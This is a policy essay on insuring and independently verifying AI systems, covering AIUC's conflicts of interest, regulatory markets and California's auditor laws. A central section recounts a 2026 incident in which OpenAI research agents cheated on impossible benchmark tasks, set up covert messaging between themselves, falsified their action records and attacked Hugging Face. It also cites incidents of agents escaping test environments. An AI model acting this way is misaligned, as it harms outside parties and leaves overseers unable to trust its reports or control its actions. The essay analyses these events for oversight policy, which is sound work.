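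Compulsory insurance can stop an activity. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that nearly all major oil terminals refuse tankers without liability insurance. Iran's exports therefore fell sharply when ships carrying its oil couldn't get insurance, even though those ships were no more likely to leak than before. If AI developers had to be insured and all their insurers withdrew after one bad year, a careful developer might have to stop work along with a careless one.

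Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, sees a benefit in insurers declining to cover AI. Companies that can't insure their AI have to bear its losses, so they have more reason to demand testing and safety standards. The lack of insurance would then produce scrutiny, the opposite of insurance crowding it out. She accepts that insurers couldn't entirely replace regulators.

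### AIUC's answer to its critics

The critic Zack Korman argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser agrees that this is the most serious question about the scheme. He adds that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older security report for software suppliers.

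Kvist answers that insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game", while Moody's had only its reputation to lose. Dattani says AIUC's commission would depend on the insurer's profit, so AIUC would earn much less or nothing after large claims.

How much this matters depends on where AIUC's income comes from. Suppose 100 companies each pay it $100,000 for certification and pay the insurer $100,000 for cover. Claims and costs take $8m of the $10m in premiums, and AIUC receives a fifth of the profit. It then earns $400,000 from insurance and $10m from certification. A year of claims bad enough to wipe out the insurer's profit would cost AIUC about 4% of its income, which is less than it would earn by passing five extra customers. Its incentives would be better if it earned most of its money from insurance.

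Kvist adds that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. A similar threat to reputation failed to restrain the rating agencies, but insurers are a tougher audience than most bond investors were because they see every claim. The threat would do little to prevent losses that insurers exclude from coverage.

AIUC also has ties to Anthropic, one of the main model developers. Kvist used to work there, and Fortune (2025) lists Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann among AIUC's early investors. Dattani said that Anthropic's deputy security chief was deeply involved in the standard. These ties bring expertise, and nothing suggests that they have affected a result. But if AIUC certifies products built on Anthropic's models, it has ties that an outside evaluator should not have.

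### The case for competing verifiers

The IVO model also has defenders. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he calls private governance and compares to bank supervision. Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813, turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

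Supporters of private verification argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. They say tests written into law would soon be outdated, while private verifiers could revise their methods as the technology changed. Fathom says the FRONTIER Act would hold verifiers to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. Fathom also says it takes no money from corporations, including AI laboratories, which removes one reason to suspect its motives. Developers would still pay the verifiers.

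King thinks competition would reward good verifiers because no developer wants one that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more. Developers might well avoid incompetent verifiers, but a thorough verifier will often be slower and more expensive than a lenient one, so competition on speed and price could make audits worse. Keeping audits rigorous would then depend on the government's threat to revoke licences, and because catastrophes are rare, officials would have few outcomes by which to judge verifiers. Fathom itself suggests improving the scheme by giving the government more power to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

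IVOs have less to lose from a mistake than Weil's insurers do, but they could be better placed to examine uninsurable dangers because their work need not be confined to losses within a policy limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, their findings would also go to a public official, whereas an insurer has no commercial reason to share its findings with one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 gives a way to test these arguments. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into software through known weaknesses. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages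 and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring system would check the records of their actions and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Some also learned to falsify their records. As far as the investigators could tell, the scoring system didn't check those records.

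OpenAI took a week to find evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It found the evidence of its agents' role on the 20th.

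An insurer could have caught several of these failures, but probably not with the scenario tests that lead to a product certificate.

| Failure | Scenario tests on a finished product | Inspection of the developer's research systems |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated on impossible tasks | Possible, if the tests include such tasks and allow enough time | Possible, from training records |
| Agents found a way to communicate | Unlikely, if the tester runs one agent at a time | Likely, if inspectors try to pass messages between test environments |
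| Agents reached the internet | Unlikely, because a product runs in a different environment | Likely, if inspectors try to break out |
| Staff didn't notice for a week | No | Likely, if inspectors stage an escape and time the response |

The model that led the attack was an internal research prototype, so customers could not buy it and a product certificate would not cover it. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses on public products and, in some cases, let it reason for far longer than customers can. OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had an impossible task and a lot of time. The hardest 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A tester who gave a public model ordinary tasks would have missed the conditions that produced the attack. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested.

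An underwriter's questionnaire might not have helped either. *When AI Goes Off-Script* advises insurers to ask what access controls keep agents within their limits, and whether a named person is accountable for each system. OpenAI could have answered that its agents ran in isolated environments without internet access, since it intended them to.

The break-in therefore supports Weil's proposal to insure the whole developer more than it supports product certificates. He cites it as a case where the precautions that prevent insurable losses would also prevent much worse ones. An insurer with continuing access might have acted sooner, because activity leading up to the breach began in May, and OpenAI admits that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

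But an insurer has a strong reason to scrutinize an AI system only if it expects to pay. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, suggests that Hugging Face's own cyber policy might well cover such an attack, but that cover for the AI's operator is much less certain. A claim on the operator's professional liability policy would usually have to show that the company failed to take reasonable steps, not merely that its agent went rogue. Insurers might also argue that the agents' attack was deliberate, and policies often exclude deliberate acts.

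Payment could also depend on how a court counts events. Suppose a policy pays up to $5m per event after a $100,000 deductible, and 700 agents in an attack each cause $50,000 of damage, or $35m in all. If the court counts the attack as one event, the insurer pays $5m. If it counts 700 events, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. An underwriter who expected a court to count 700 events would have little reason to inspect the research systems.

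### Who investigated

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the attack. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, with heavy help from AI. Their account of the agents' motives corrected the common belief that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's answers.

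They also depended on OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from their review. It could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by the California State Senate, the model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

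Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. METR also relies on free access elsewhere. An attacker who broke into one of its systems spent three weeks using stolen credentials and consumed credits worth about $600,000, which METR (2026) says the model developer had provided for free.

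This investigation was the most detailed outside scrutiny of the attack, but it was not independent, because OpenAI chose the investigators and controlled their access. A certificate would therefore have had little independent scrutiny to displace. The greater danger may be that certificates make independent scrutiny harder to establish, if lawmakers conclude that somebody is already checking. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

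An insurer could sometimes get access without an invitation, because it can make cooperation a condition of cover. That access would help others only if the insurer shared what it learned.

### Four safeguards

Weil wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and he compares this to the prices and policy wording they already file with regulators. Those filings wouldn't be enough, because they describe a formula rather than an individual developer's results. A useful assessment would state which version of the system the evaluator tested, what the system could do without approval, which tests it failed, and the policy's limit and exclusions. It would also list earlier assessments, so a developer couldn't hide its failures by changing evaluators.

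Publishing a report on an unrepaired weakness helps attackers, and staff may be less frank if the public will read what they say. Regulators could receive the full report immediately and publish most of it after the repairs. The FRONTIER Act's rule that the government and the developer receive the assessment at the same time is a good start, because the developer can't edit it before the government sees it.

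Liability for false assessments would give certifiers a reason to care about losses above the policy limit. In the earlier example, a certifier that ignored signs of system B's catastrophic risk expected to lose about $9,000 a year through damage to its reputation. If it were liable for up to $1bn of the harm, the expected cost would be about $900,000, probably far more than its fee. But if it had only $20m in assets, the expected cost would be $18,000, so certifiers would also need to meet a capital requirement. They should be liable for carelessness but not for every honest mistake, or they would refuse to assess the systems that most need examination.

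Refusing automatic legal credit is the easiest safeguard to adopt because it needs no new institution, but some companies will not volunteer for an audit that earns them no protection. Dattani also opposes safe harbours that free companies from responsibility for the risks they create. AIUC has a commercial reason to agree with Weil here, since a company that can't be sued needs less insurance, but the argument is sound. A court can still consider a good audit without presuming that the developer was careful.

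The most valuable safeguard is probably to stop developers from choosing their evaluators, which was part of the package that worked in the Gujarat trial. Letting the insurer choose the evaluator solves only part of the problem, because the developer still chooses the insurer and can leave one whose evaluator it finds too strict. A public body could assign evaluators at random and pay them from a levy on developers. The Gujarat trial also used repeat visits and flat fees, so random assignment alone might achieve much less.

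Neither California nor the FRONTIER Act goes that far. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed with SB 813, bars auditors whose financial or other interests would impair their objectivity. An auditor also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company. These limits are sensible, but the company still picks the auditor.

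Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 brought forward some of the laws' deadlines and raised the possibility of stationing IVOs inside leading AI companies. An IVO with a permanent office could see far more than METR saw in six days. But an IVO chosen and paid by the company would have a financial reason to be lenient, unlike METR, which took no payment.
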